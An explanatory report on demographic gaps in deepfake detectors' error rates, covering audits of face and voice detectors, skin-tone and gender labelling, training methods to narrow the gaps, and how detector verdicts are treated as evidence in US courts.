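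For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) avoided some of these problems by recruiting 496 people in 45 countries. The participants recorded themselves on their own webcams, agreed to have deepfakes made of them, and reported their own sex and ethnicity. In most comparisons, a detector's AUC differed by less than four points between women and men or between white and non-white participants. The largest gap was 6.4 points. SpeechForensics, which checks whether speech matches lip movements, had an AUC of 81.1% for white participants and 74.7% for non-white participants.

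This is the most reassuring of the video tests, but I have some reservations. SpeechForensics was also the best detector overall. Many of the others were poor, and a detector that is close to guessing for everybody has little room for a gap between groups. The group "non-white" combines Black, Asian, mixed and other participants, so the average could hide a problem that affects only one of them. The collection has almost 400,000 clips, but only a fifth of the participants were in the test set. If that set had the same ethnic mix as the whole collection, the figure for non-white people rests on fewer than 30 individuals, and thousands of fakes of the same few people add little information about everybody else.

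The size of a gap can also depend on the threshold. Wu and colleagues set one threshold for everybody in their collection of talking-head videos and measured how many fakes a detector called FTCN caught:

| Overall false positive rate allowed | Fakes of women caught | Fakes of men caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.1% | 31.2% | 42.8% |

At the looser threshold there was almost no gender gap. At the stricter one, which suits a platform that scans millions of genuine videos, FTCN was much worse at catching fakes of women. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 3.6 to 19.7 points. However, the test had only 291 genuine videos, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives. The threshold therefore depends on the highest-scoring genuine video and might have been different with another sample.

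Wu and colleagues also trained four detectors on demographically balanced data. All four reached an AUC above 99.5%, but their equalised-odds gaps across eight groups by gender and race ranged from 5.6 points for Adapter to 31.0 points for FTCN. The intervals are wide, at 2.7 to 14.7 points for Adapter and 21.1 to 68.7 for FTCN. When age was added to make 48 groups, the gaps for FTCN and Xception both reached the maximum of 100 points, though in groups so small a handful of errors can produce a gap that large.

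### Which group fares worst

The tests do not point to one group that detectors always treat worst. Even a single collection can produce different answers.

| Test | Measure | Group with the worst result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 audit, first version of Xception | Overall error rate | White women |
| 2021 audit, Xception trained on blended images | False positive rate | Asian women |
| 2021 audit, Xception trained on blended images | Detection rate | African men |
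| AI-Face, original analysis | False positive rate | People with light skin; women |
| AI-Face, later analysis | False positive rate | People with dark skin |
| TalkingHeadBench | Accuracy | African Americans |
| BabelFake, SpeechForensics | AUC | Non-white people |
| Fair Talking-Bench, by type of fake | Accuracy | Black people |
| Fair Talking-Bench, FTCN at the strict threshold | Detection rate | Women; among racial groups, white people |

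Some of these results are compatible because they concern different errors. A detector that tends to label a group's recordings as fake will wrongly flag more of the group's genuine recordings but miss fewer of its fakes.

The last two rows may be an example. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for Black faces and highest for white faces with nearly all of their eight generators. But FTCN at the strict threshold caught 45.1% of fakes of Black people and 32.5% of fakes of white people. The 95% intervals for those two rates overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Someone who read only one of these results could misjudge which groups need protection and from which kind of error.

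How much a detector's accuracy differs between groups also depends on its training data. Segna and colleagues tested the same network, (B)RAVEn, after training its final layer on either of two collections, DeepSpeak or MAVOS-DD. With DeepSpeak, its AUC differed by less than 1.6 points between the sexes and between white and non-white participants. With MAVOS-DD, the gaps were larger and consistently favoured women and white people. For example, in the version that analyses both sound and picture, AUC was 75.8% for women and 72.2% for men. A finding that this kind of detector is biased against men may therefore apply only to some trained copies.

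In *Bias-free?*, Panda, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested several trained copies of each of the leading image detectors, as their developers had trained them. They used images from recent generators and genuine images from balanced datasets. Accuracy and precision varied only slightly by age, ethnicity and gender, and Panda and colleagues conclude that modern image detectors are fair across all three.

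Panda and colleagues' approach has an advantage. Lin and colleagues retrained every detector on AI-Face, where fewer than 1% of faces have light skin, so the gaps they measured partly reflect that dataset, and a detector trained on other data might not have them. The study by Panda and colleagues makes it implausible that all image detectors have large racial gaps in accuracy. But a detector can have similar accuracy and precision for two groups and very unequal false positive rates, as Trinh and Liu's second Xception did for men and women, so the study doesn't settle whether false positive rates are similar across racial groups.

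### Labels guessed by software

To compare groups, researchers have to assign each person to one. BabelFake's participants reported their own groups. Xiong and colleagues used FairFace, a program that estimates race, gender and age from a face. Wu and colleagues also started with FairFace's estimates, but had eight trained people correct them. An expert then checked samples and sent back any batch in which more than 10% of the checked labels were wrong.

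AI-Face has far too many images for that. For most of them, a program trained on photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia estimated gender and age. To estimate skin tone, other software picked out the skin in each picture, found its dominant colour and matched it to the nearest of the ten shades on the Monk scale, a standard skin-tone scale. This estimate can presumably be too pale in strong light and too dark in shadow.

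Lin and colleagues had three people label samples of the images and treated the majority label as correct. On two random samples of 1,000 images, the software's gender labels matched the majority 91% and 92% of the time. Images where AI-Face's labels conflicted with those of older collections were probably harder. On those, the software's gender labels matched in 87% and 92% of cases, and its age labels in 86% and 77%. This comparison did not cover skin tone.

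Random labelling errors make gaps look smaller than they are, because they mix the groups together. Suppose a detector's true false positive rates are 5% for men and 15% for women, and software gives 8% of each group the wrong gender. If there are equally many men and women, the measured rates will be

men: 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 15% = 5.8%

women: 0.92 × 15% + 0.08 × 5% = 14.2%.

The measured gap is 8.4 points instead of 10, which is a tolerable error. If the labelling mistakes are random, AI-Face's gender gaps are more likely to be too low than too high. But the mistakes may not be random, because a blurred or badly lit photograph could cause both the labelling software and the detector to make errors. The measured gap could then be too high or too low.

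Labelling errors distort results for small groups much more. The two most common skin shades in AI-Face account for 66% of the faces, and the three lightest shades together account for 0.97%. If the software mislabelled 1% of the faces in the two common shades as light, those faces would make up about two-thirds of the "light" group. Any claim about how well detectors work on light-skinned people in AI-Face therefore depends on almost perfect skin-tone labels.

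Fakes are also harder to assign to a group. A face invented by a generator belongs to nobody, so its label can only describe what it looks like. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body, and the two may belong to different groups. False positive rates avoid this problem because they are measured on genuine recordings of real people, who can in principle be asked which group they belong to. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used Casual Conversations v2, a collection of only genuine faces in which people reported their own gender. UnivFD, which had the smallest skin-tone gap on AI-Face, wrongly flagged 32% of these faces, the highest share of the 12 detectors, and had the largest gender gap, at 7.6 points. UCF flagged 7%, with a gap of 2.2 points.

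### Voice detectors

Researchers started measuring group differences in voice detectors later than in face detectors, and there is less evidence. According to *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), studies of voice detectors still rarely use fairness metrics. Most report accuracy or the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally frequent. The equal error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that at this threshold a detector flags 8% of genuine recordings of women and 2% of genuine recordings of men, but misses 2% of fakes of women and 8% of fakes of men. If the groups are the same size, the equal error rate is 5%, which does not show that women are four times as likely as men to have a genuine recording rejected.

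*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* therefore compares the sexes on five metrics, including equalised odds. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, using the AASIST detector and the ASVspoof5 speech collection. Differences between men and women persisted across the five metrics, although the equal error rate did not show them. Which sex's voices are classified more accurately may again vary. An earlier study that both papers discuss used a gender-balanced collection and found higher accuracy for female voices.

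Both papers also discuss a study of voice detectors that compared speakers by gender, age, accent and language. It found differences by accent and language as well, and these grew when the training recordings were demographically unbalanced. *DeepFense* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing voice detectors, includes a fairness score for gender, language and sound quality. The score adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and is zero when a detector treats all groups alike. It is useful for ranking detectors but less useful to a person whose recording is in dispute, because it cannot be converted into a false positive rate for speakers like her.

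Sound quality can also make error rates differ between groups, even though it is not a demographic trait. People with cheap phones or bad connections make worse recordings, and if a detector is more likely to flag poor sound as fake, it will flag their recordings more often.

Segna and colleagues tested detectors in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish. No language was consistently the hardest, but individual detectors did better in some languages than in others. One trained on the FakeAVCeleb collection had an AUC of 76.4% in German and 67.1% in Spanish, a larger gap than any Segna and colleagues report by sex or ethnicity. SpeechForensics, by contrast, did best in Spanish. A version of (B)RAVEn that used only the sound had AUCs ranging from 56.8% in English to 64.4% in Spanish, so it was of little use in any of the five languages.

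All five are European languages with plenty of recorded speech. The false positive rates of the lip-sync detector LADDER differed far more between languages than the error rates in BabelFake did. Speech impairments need separate tests, because comparisons by accent or gender cannot show how accurate detectors are for people who stammer or whose speech has changed after a stroke. Such speech may well be rare in the genuine recordings used to train detectors.

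### Outside the laboratory

Researchers measured nearly all of these gaps on laboratory collections, where they know which recordings are fake because they or their colleagues made them. Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar material. When Wu and colleagues ran 17 existing detectors on their talking-head videos without retraining, 15 had an AUC below 72%, and several did worse than guessing.

Detectors can fail even on fakes from generators they were trained on. After training on Wu and colleagues' balanced data, Xception had an AUC of 99.98% in the standard test, where the genuine and fake videos showed different people. Its AUC fell to 46% in a test where each fake showed the same person as a genuine video. Wu and colleagues suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise which faces tended to be fake. This matters for political deepfakes because a candidate shown in a fake video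 also appears in many genuine ones.

Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that the gaps between groups grow as accuracy falls. When they tested their 12 detectors on DF-Platter, a collection of deepfakes of Indian people based on YouTube videos, instead of AI-Face, AUC fell from about 98% to between 66% and 85%. The summed equalised-odds gap between men and women increased for 11 of the 12 detectors, from 6.1 to 22.2 points in the worst case. On another unfamiliar collection, of wholly generated faces, the gap increased for ten of them. Editing the images had less predictable effects. Blurring, cropping, rotation and compression made the detectors less accurate, but some became fairer after rotation.

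These are research collections, and recordings that have actually circulated are a harder test. The poor results of BitMind's video detector on social media deepfakes are probably closer to what a platform can expect than the results on AI-Face. Deepfake-Eval-2024, an early collection of circulated recordings, consists of material that spread online in 2024. It is useful for measuring overall accuracy but poorly suited to comparing groups. Wu and colleagues list it among the collections that are not balanced by race, gender or age, and it can't be balanced by making more fakes, because it is valuable only if everything in it was really posted.

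Comparing error rates between groups in real use would require many recordings from each group, reliable knowledge of which are genuine and, ideally, people's own descriptions of themselves. To measure false alarms, a platform could ask volunteers to describe themselves and then count how often its detector flags their real videos, much as Lin and colleagues did with the Casual Conversations dataset. Detection rates are harder to measure because the count leaves out deepfakes that nobody has recognised.

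### Commercial tools

None of the audits described above gives error rates by group for a commercial detector. They test research models that the auditors could download or train themselves. Some overall figures exist for commercial products, including those from Neural Defend's comparison of rival voice detectors and from the test in *Fit for Purpose?* of three tools on political videos.

The research figures can't be assumed to hold for a product that a court or platform has bought. Vendors use their own training data and thresholds, and the research shows that changing either can remove, create or reverse a gap. Vendors still can't fairly dismiss the research for that reason. The 12 detectors on AI-Face all had excellent AUCs, but 11 of them had skin-tone gaps of more than six points, so a high overall score in a sales brochure is no evidence that a product treats groups alike.

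## Why the gaps arise and how far training can close them

A rule that requires similar error rates for all groups makes sense only if developers can meet it. They now can on a benchmark, where the best recent method brings the equalised-odds gap across six groups below two percentage points with no loss of overall accuracy. But when researchers train a detector on one collection of recordings and test it on others, even the fairest detectors have gaps of 7 to 30 points.

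### What causes the gaps

The most commonly cited cause is unbalanced training data. Training adjusts a detector to lower its average error, and a group with few images barely affects the average. The AI-Face dataset has about 485,000 training images of women with medium skin and 4,600 of men with light skin. A change that makes the detector slightly more accurate on the first group and noticeably less accurate on the second will usually lower the average error.

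The mix of genuine and fake images within each group matters too. Ju, Hu and colleagues, in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, treat this as a separate imbalance. If nine in ten training images of a group are fake, a detector can do well by labelling images of that group "fake" more readily, and it will then flag more of the group's genuine recordings as fake.

*FairReL* offers some direct evidence that unbalanced training data is harmful. It compares two versions of a general-purpose vision model further trained as deepfake detectors, one on balanced data and the other on unbalanced data. Balanced training moved the average internal representations of six groups only moderately apart, while unbalanced training moved them much further. Greater separation makes it easier for a detector to treat someone's group as evidence of fakery, though it is not itself a measure of errors.

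Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. Light-skinned men are the smallest group in AI-Face, yet in the disputed figures discussed earlier, Ezeakunne and colleagues report the highest false positive rates for dark-skinned people. They attribute these errors to skin texture, a false cue. Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a verdict, show EfficientNet-B4 and DAG-FDD responding to broad areas of skin on genuine faces. If AI-generated faces tend to have unusually smooth skin, for example, a detector may learn to treat smoothness as a sign of fakery and flag real people with smooth skin.

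*FairReL* splits a network's internal map of a face into coarse and fine detail. The demographic groups differed most in the coarse detail, which reflects skin tone, lighting and colour. Genuine and fake faces differed more in the fine detail, such as texture and the edges where a forger has blended two images. This doesn't fully match the heat maps, because skin texture is fine detail. The two teams studied different networks, so both could be right about their own.

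If detectors do pick up coarse appearance, lighting could widen the gaps because it changes how light or dark a face looks. Compression could also widen them because it tends to discard fine detail, which would leave detectors with less real evidence and could make them rely more on appearance. This is plausible but unproven. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* compares several detectors on compressed, noisy and blurred images, but that comparison cannot show whether compression caused the gaps.

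Trinh and Liu suggested in their 2021 audit that face swaps between people of different ethnicities may give detectors another false cue. When a training set contains such swaps, a mismatch between face and body becomes a sign of fakery, and the kind of face pasted most often may become one too. None of the training methods described below isolates this effect. To test for it properly, researchers would train the same network separately on swaps within ethnic groups and on swaps between them, then compare the errors on genuine faces.

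### Balancing the training data

Balancing the training data by discarding images from larger groups can make a detector less accurate and widen the gaps between groups. Ju and colleagues cut every group in FaceForensics++, a widely used collection of manipulated videos, to the size of the smallest. This left the detector with too few faces to learn from, and its AUC fell from 92.8% to 83.2%. Its overall false positive rate rose from 22% to 51%, and the gap in false positive rates across eight groups defined by gender and race grew from 17.9 to 28.9 points.

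Developers can instead keep every image and draw more often from the small groups, but this repeats faces rather than adding new ones. Ezeakunne and colleagues draw 300,000 images per pass from AI-Face. If a sixth of those show light-skinned men, each of the 4,600 available images of such men appears about 11 times per pass. In a smaller trial, balanced sampling alone reduced the gap across six groups from 17.2 to 14.3 points and lowered AUC slightly.

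### Penalising errors on the worst-off group

Developers can also change what training tries to minimise. That quantity is the loss, a number that grows as a detector's scores get further from the truth. Ju and colleagues proposed two such changes, DAG-FDD and DAW-FDD. DAG-FDD needs no demographic labels. It replaces the average loss over all *n* images with

min over *λ* of: *λ* + (1 / *αn*) × Σ max(0, *ℓ*ᵢ − *λ*),

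where *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on image *i*. This is the average loss on the worst *α* share of the images. No group that makes up at least that share can have a higher average loss, because no set of images that large is worse on average than the worst ones. Lowering this quantity therefore protects every group above a certain size, without anyone having to name the groups.

The smallest share *α* that Ju and colleagues tried was 10%, far above the share of light-skinned men in AI-Face. Setting *α* low enough to protect that group would make training depend on a tiny set of the hardest images, some of which may be hard only because they are mislabelled.

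DAW-FDD uses demographic labels to calculate the loss on the hardest images within each group, then concentrates on the groups where that loss is highest. Over five training runs on FaceForensics++, it cut the average gap in false positive rates from 24.0 to 11.5 percentage points and raised AUC from 95.0% to 97.4%. The ordinary detector's gap had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs, so results from a single run may be unreliable.

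*Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced PG-FDD, a method meant to keep a detector fair when it is used on a different dataset. It trains separate parts of a network to represent the background, the person's demographic traits, the marks of particular forgery methods and the marks that forgeries have in common. The detector bases its verdict on the common marks and the demographic traits, and is trained with a penalty like DAW-FDD's. Training also favours network settings where small changes do not raise the loss much, in the hope that these will work better on new material.

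These methods helped much less on AI-Face, where two of the three were less fair than an ordinary Xception detector. The gap across the six groups was 10.5 points for Xception, 9.6 for PG-FDD, 12.2 for DAG-FDD and 16.6 for DAW-FDD.

### Invariant learning

In October 2026 Ezeakunne and colleagues published a method that did far better on the same benchmark. Invariant learning tries to make a detector rely only on cues that work equally well for everyone. Their version has three steps:

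1. Train the detector for one pass on balanced samples, with penalties for gaps between groups in the average score of all images and of genuine images.
2. Hold the detector fixed and sort the six groups into bins so that its loss differs as much as possible between bins. Groups that suffer from the same false cue can end up together.
3. Adjust the detector to reduce its ordinary loss, the two gaps and an invariance penalty. Then return to step 2 with the next batch of images.

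The invariance penalty works by asking whether any bin would benefit from rescaled scores. Suppose that we multiply the detector's raw scores by a number *w*, and let *L*ₖ(*w*) be the resulting loss in bin *k*. The penalty is

Σₖ (slope of *L*ₖ at *w* = 1)².

If the detector is overconfident about dark-skinned faces, a *w* below 1 would lower the loss in their bin, so the slope of that loss is not zero and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero only when the scores need no rescaling in any bin.

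Ezeakunne and colleagues tested the parts of the method by training the same network for 15 passes with different parts switched on, on 50,000 images:

| Training | AUC | False positive rate | Equalised-odds gap, six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% | 12.2% | 17.2 points |
| Balanced sampling | 98.0% | 12.7% | 14.3 points |
| Balanced sampling and gap penalties | 93.9% | 100% | Meaningless: flags everything |
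| Full method | 98.3% | 9.2% | 6.5 points |
| Full method, bins fixed as the six groups | 98.2% | 9.7% | 7.0 points |

With the gap penalties but no invariance penalty, the detector called every image fake. The easiest way to remove a gap in average scores is to give every image nearly the same score. The detector still ranked most fakes above genuine images (AUC 93.9%), but it scored every image above the threshold. More data did not help, as the same thing happened in every pass with 300,000 images.

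Ezeakunne and colleagues conclude that the invariance penalty is needed for stability. That is true of their set-up, but their other paper, *FYC*, suggests another way to avoid the collapse. In it, they start from finished detectors, penalise only the gap on genuine images and phase the penalty in gradually. All four detectors they tried became fairer and more accurate without an invariance penalty. The last row of the table also suggests that the elaborate sorting into bins adds little.

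At full scale, Ezeakunne and colleagues' invariant detector reached an AUC of 99.4% and an equalised-odds gap of 1.5 points. PG-FDD, the next best of the ten detectors they compared it with, had a gap of 9.6 points. They left out UnivFD, which has a gap of 6.1. The invariant detector's false positive rate was no higher than 3.4% for any group and its detection rate no lower than 97%, so it did not narrow the gap by getting worse for the better-served groups. Its gap between age groups was only 1.1 points, although training used no age labels.

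These figures call for caution because they come from one full training run. Ezeakunne and colleagues also seem to have used the test images to choose which training pass to keep, since the fairness score behind their choice, 6.09, exactly matches the one calculated from the published test results. The next pass scored 6.35, so this probably made the results look only slightly better than they should.

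The paper's suggestion that the method works by removing the skin-texture cue is also doubtful. A simple program could identify a person's group from the detector's internal representation 41% of the time, compared with 17% for always naming the most common group. The figure was only 22% for PG-FDD, which had a much larger gap. A detector apparently doesn't need to discard information about people's groups to treat them alike.

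### Correcting a finished detector

Many organisations buy a detector and cannot retrain it from scratch. *FYC* describes a method for adjusting an existing detector that takes 10 to 15 hours on a single graphics processor, but it requires access to the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most widens the gap between groups in average scores on genuine images. The method then calculates a correction from the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This is meant to keep the gap small even if the weights change slightly.

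The method then sets a separate threshold for each group, choosing the one with the largest difference between detection rate and false positive rate. After both stages, the gap fell from 12.2 to 3.7 points for DAG-FDD and from 10.5 to 6.5 for Xception, averaged over three runs. Ezeakunne and colleagues say the thresholds add further gains, which is right for overall false positives but mostly wrong for the gap. By their percentages, Xception's gap was about 2.7 points before they set separate thresholds, and the gaps for DAG-FDD and PG-FDD were also smaller then. Choosing the best threshold for each group separately does not necessarily give the groups equal error rates.

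Separate thresholds also have a practical drawback, because a person or program must classify everyone by gender and skin tone before the detector can give a result. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) describes a method that avoids this. It leaves the original detector unchanged and feeds its score into a small second network, along with 512 numbers that a face recognition program uses to describe the face. The second network learns from genuine and fake examples when to raise or lower the score. It needs no demographic labels, but the 512 numbers still give it a good deal of demographic information.

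On OpenForensics, a collection of faces in everyday scenes, this method raised Xception's accuracy from 94.9% to 95.6%. Accuracy in the worst of 14 groups by gender and ethnicity rose from 92.9% to 94.1%. But the summed equalised-odds gap fell only from 20.7 to 20.3 points, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 5.3 to 6.3. The method would therefore help a vendor reach a minimum accuracy for each group but do little to satisfy a rule requiring equal error rates.

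Brown and Russell also tried setting a separate threshold for each labelled group to maximise accuracy in the worst-performing group. On Xception, accuracy in the worst-performing group instead fell to 87.0%, and the summed gap nearly tripled, to 60.8 points. Presumably the thresholds suited the images used to set them but not the test images, a particular risk with small groups.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

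*Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* starts from the claim that existing methods often reduce accuracy to improve fairness, and it names PG-FDD as an example. But in its own tables, PG-FDD has a higher AUC than the ordinary detector on all four datasets, with both networks tested.

There is better evidence elsewhere that narrowing the gap can reduce accuracy. When Ju and colleagues applied DAW-FDD to Celeb-DF, the gap in false positive rates fell from 11.8 to 3.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.2%. AUC rose slightly, but the balance between the two types of error shifted. The overall false positive rate dropped from 13.0% to 2.1%, while the share of fakes missed rose from 4% to 15%. Flagging so few genuine recordings leaves little room for a gap in false positives between groups.

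Some methods also reduce the detector's ability to tell fakes from genuine recordings. One alternative in *FairReL* trains the detector so that a second network cannot predict people's groups from the detector's internal representation. On Celeb-DF, this lowered AUC from 78.5% to 77.9% and narrowed the equalised-odds gap by less than a point. Another variant makes the groups' average representations alike without keeping genuine and fake images apart. This blurs the difference between genuine and fake, so its AUC was more than three points lower than the full method's.

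Fine-tuning in *FYC*, however, raised AUC for all four detectors. This doesn't show that fairness improves accuracy, because the detectors also received up to 15 extra passes of training, and the paper didn't compare them with detectors trained equally long without a fairness penalty. The small-scale trial of invariant learning is a cleaner test, because every version had the same network and the same number of images and passes. In that trial, the gap fell by more than 10 points and AUC did not change.

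Making a detector fairer does not always make it less accurate, because detectors are still far enough from perfect that a better method can often improve both. Accuracy falls when a developer closes the gap by moving the threshold or suppressing useful evidence.

### New datasets and new generators

Most of these results come from test images that resemble the training images, but in use the fakes will often come from tools developed after the detector was trained. Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fairness gain on one dataset can disappear on another. They trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on DFD, which contains different people and fakes. DAW-FDD had reduced the equalised-odds gap from 17.7 to 10.6 points on FaceForensics++, but on DFD its gap was 29.4 points, slightly worse than the ordinary detector's 28.5.

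Their explanation is that a large network can memorise both the forgeries and the demographic patterns in its training data, so a penalty may equalise errors only on that data. Removing the part of PG-FDD's training that favours stable settings made its false positive rates more unequal on all three collections outside its training data, which supports this explanation.

*FairReL* repeats the exercise with newer detectors and fixes the threshold in advance on FaceForensics++, as a vendor would have to do. The table gives AUC and then the equalised-odds gap, in points, across six groups by gender and race:

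| Detector | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Xception | 70.9%; gap 16.8 | 76.7%; gap 18.1 | 60.6%; gap 37.2 |
| GenD, built to handle new fakes | 80.9%; gap 11.1 | 86.4%; gap 17.8 | 66.9%; gap 41.4 |
| PG-FDD | 75.4%; gap 9.1 | 82.3%; gap 10.3 | 63.7%; gap 34.0 |
| FairReL | 80.6%; gap 7.0 | 86.1%; gap 9.0 | 66.3%; gap 30.0 |

Some of the fairness carries over. FairReL has the smallest gap on every collection, and its AUC is less than one point below GenD's. A detector can also get better at recognising new fakes without becoming fairer, since GenD's gap on DFDC is larger than the ordinary detector's. None of these detectors is accurate or fair enough on DFDC to rely on.

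A smaller gap between groups on unfamiliar material can also be misleading. Brown and Russell trained detectors on several kinds of manipulation and tested them on one left out, Face2Face, which transfers one person's expressions to another's face. With the Xception network, a fairness method called DAID had the smallest summed gap, at 50.4 points, but was right only 18% of the time in its worst group. Brown and Russell attribute such apparent advantages largely to detectors approaching guesswork. Their own correction raised Xception's accuracy on this test from 41.4% to 63.9%, but the summed gap grew from 58.3 to 96.4 points. With a smaller network, MobileNet, the correction raised accuracy and reduced the gap, so a buyer could not have predicted its effect on fairness from the method alone.

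The invariant detector with the 1.5-point gap has not been tested this way. Ezeakunne and colleagues measured it separately on four of the collections that supplied AI-Face's images, and the gap ranged from 5.6 points on DFD to 24.1 on FaceForensics++. Some groups in these subsets are probably tiny, so the larger figures are uncertain. Even so, a detector with a small gap on a pooled benchmark may have large gaps on its parts. Ezeakunne and colleagues acknowledge that these tests were easier than a new generator would be, because the detector had trained on other images from the same sources.

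A vendor could therefore probably keep the gap between groups within a limit of a few points on AI-Face today, with about a day of computing. This makes it hard to defend a large gap on familiar material as technically unavoidable. No method tested so far can guarantee the same limit for recordings from next year's generators, and a rule that accepted one benchmark result as lasting proof would be assuming that the gap stays small as generators change.

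## How a detector's verdict enters a court case

No US federal rule of evidence deals specifically with deepfakes or the programs that detect them. Judges apply older rules, which make it easy to show a jury a disputed video but harder to present a detector's verdict on it. A federal committee has drafted two new rules, but neither is in force and the project may be losing support.

Suppose a woman sues a man for assault and offers a video that she filmed on her phone. The man says it is a deepfake. A detector's result could come up at four points:

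| Stage | Who decides, and by what test | How a detector's result can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hearing | Lawyers or investigators choose what to use; the evidence rules do not yet apply | As a reason to rely on the video or drop it |
| Authentication | The judge, under Rule 901: could a reasonable jury find the video genuine? | As support for either side |
| Expert evidence | The judge, under Rule 702: is the expert's method reliable? | As part of an examiner's opinion |
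| Trial | The jury: is the video genuine, and what does it prove? | As testimony or an exhibit, open to attack by the other side |

### The low bar for the recording

Rule 901(a) requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that an exhibit is what the party offering it claims (quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI*, 2025). The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could conclude that the video is probably genuine. The woman could meet this standard by testifying that she filmed the video and that it shows what happened.

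She would seldom need a detector's verdict of "genuine", though it would help her. If the detector labelled the video fake, that would help the man, but the judge would normally still admit the video, because a reasonable jury could believe her testimony. The jury would then weigh her testimony against the detector's verdict.

Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts rules for the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks this bar is too low for deepfakes. In an April memorandum published by U.S. Courts (2026), he discusses *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia about a recorded phone call. The defendant said the voice was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra points out that deepfakes can fool people who know the voice.

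State courts have similar rules but disagree about how to apply them. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarises *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history. The defendant's lawyer cited well-known examples of deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

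In February 2026, New York's highest court took a stricter view in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about videos that seemed to show an adult having sex with a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The furniture in them matched the real room, but the majority gave this little weight because deepfakes often build on footage of real places. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, the majority also relied on the bizarre way the clips came to light and the long delay between their creation and recovery. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the only basis for suspecting a deepfake was that a man who had held the videos was good with technology. She asked what kind of expert a party would now need whenever an opponent claimed a video was a deepfake.

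A detector's result could affect a case under either approach. In New York, people with genuine videos now have more reason to obtain a favourable result in advance, and a false positive could get those videos excluded. In Iowa, a result of "fake" might supply the specific evidence that Amyda's lawyer lacked.

Some federal judges also want stricter standards for admitting video. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (2026), the trial court had admitted home security footage with gaps, the longest lasting at least 22 minutes, although no witness explained how the camera worked or why parts were missing. The appeals court declined to rehear the case in July. According to a dissent, advances in AI video are a reason to be stricter about the foundation for such recordings.

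### The higher bar for the detector

A party that wants the jury to hear a detector's verdict will usually call an expert, and Rule 702 then requires the party to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said that judges can consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

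A detector's error rate is hard to state because it changes with the threshold, the type of fake and the source of the footage. LADDER's threshold was meant to allow 1% false positives but allowed at least 35% on another collection. A vendor's benchmark result may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable the detector is on the video in dispute.

Capra's memorandum reprints an article from *The Legal Intelligencer* that criticises tools for reporting, say, an 86% likelihood that a video is fake without considering whether compression, editing effects or natural variation in lighting could explain the result. Such a score may not even be a probability; BitMind's scores, for example, are not. A jury would learn more from an expert who said how often the tool, at a stated threshold, flags genuine and fake recordings similar to the one in dispute.

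Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose *Forbes* article the memorandum also reprints, prefers to examine the phone rather than the file. A genuine photograph normally sits among thousands of others, with consistent timestamps, location data and system records. An invented "threatening message" may have no matching entry in the phone's message database. Daniel makes his living from this work, but his argument is sound because these records provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the picture looks. The method can still fail if someone photographs an AI image on a screen, which gives the fake a real camera's records. It also requires a device, and in *Amyda* there was none to examine.

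Expert evidence is also expensive, even against a weak claim. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 case in Nevada, a man suing over a fight with casino security alleged that deepfake technology had been used to make him appear to say things he hadn't said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police submitted a declaration that they could not add material to their footage, the casino company Caesars submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the videos before rejecting the claim. A casino company can afford expert evidence more easily than most people whose genuine video is challenged as fake.

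Judges sometimes rely on their own eyes and ears instead. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California judge found that two video exhibits were deepfakes after comparing them with another video of the woman they supposedly showed. The speakers in the exhibits sounded monotone and robotic, they did not pause where a real speaker would be expected to, and their mouth movements did not match their words. The judge dismissed the whole case as a sanction. Capra says this was apparently one of the worst deepfakes ever. Even so, the judge admitted that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether the other suspect exhibits were genuine. The same clues could mislead a judge in a different case, because a stroke or a neurological illness can make real speech flat and change its rhythm, so it matters that this judge had another video for comparison.

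### What the jury can tell for itself

Once the judge admits the woman's video, the man can still argue to the jury that it is fake. But judges can stop a general attack on all recordings. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judgment for the defence was set aside after the defence lawyer told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

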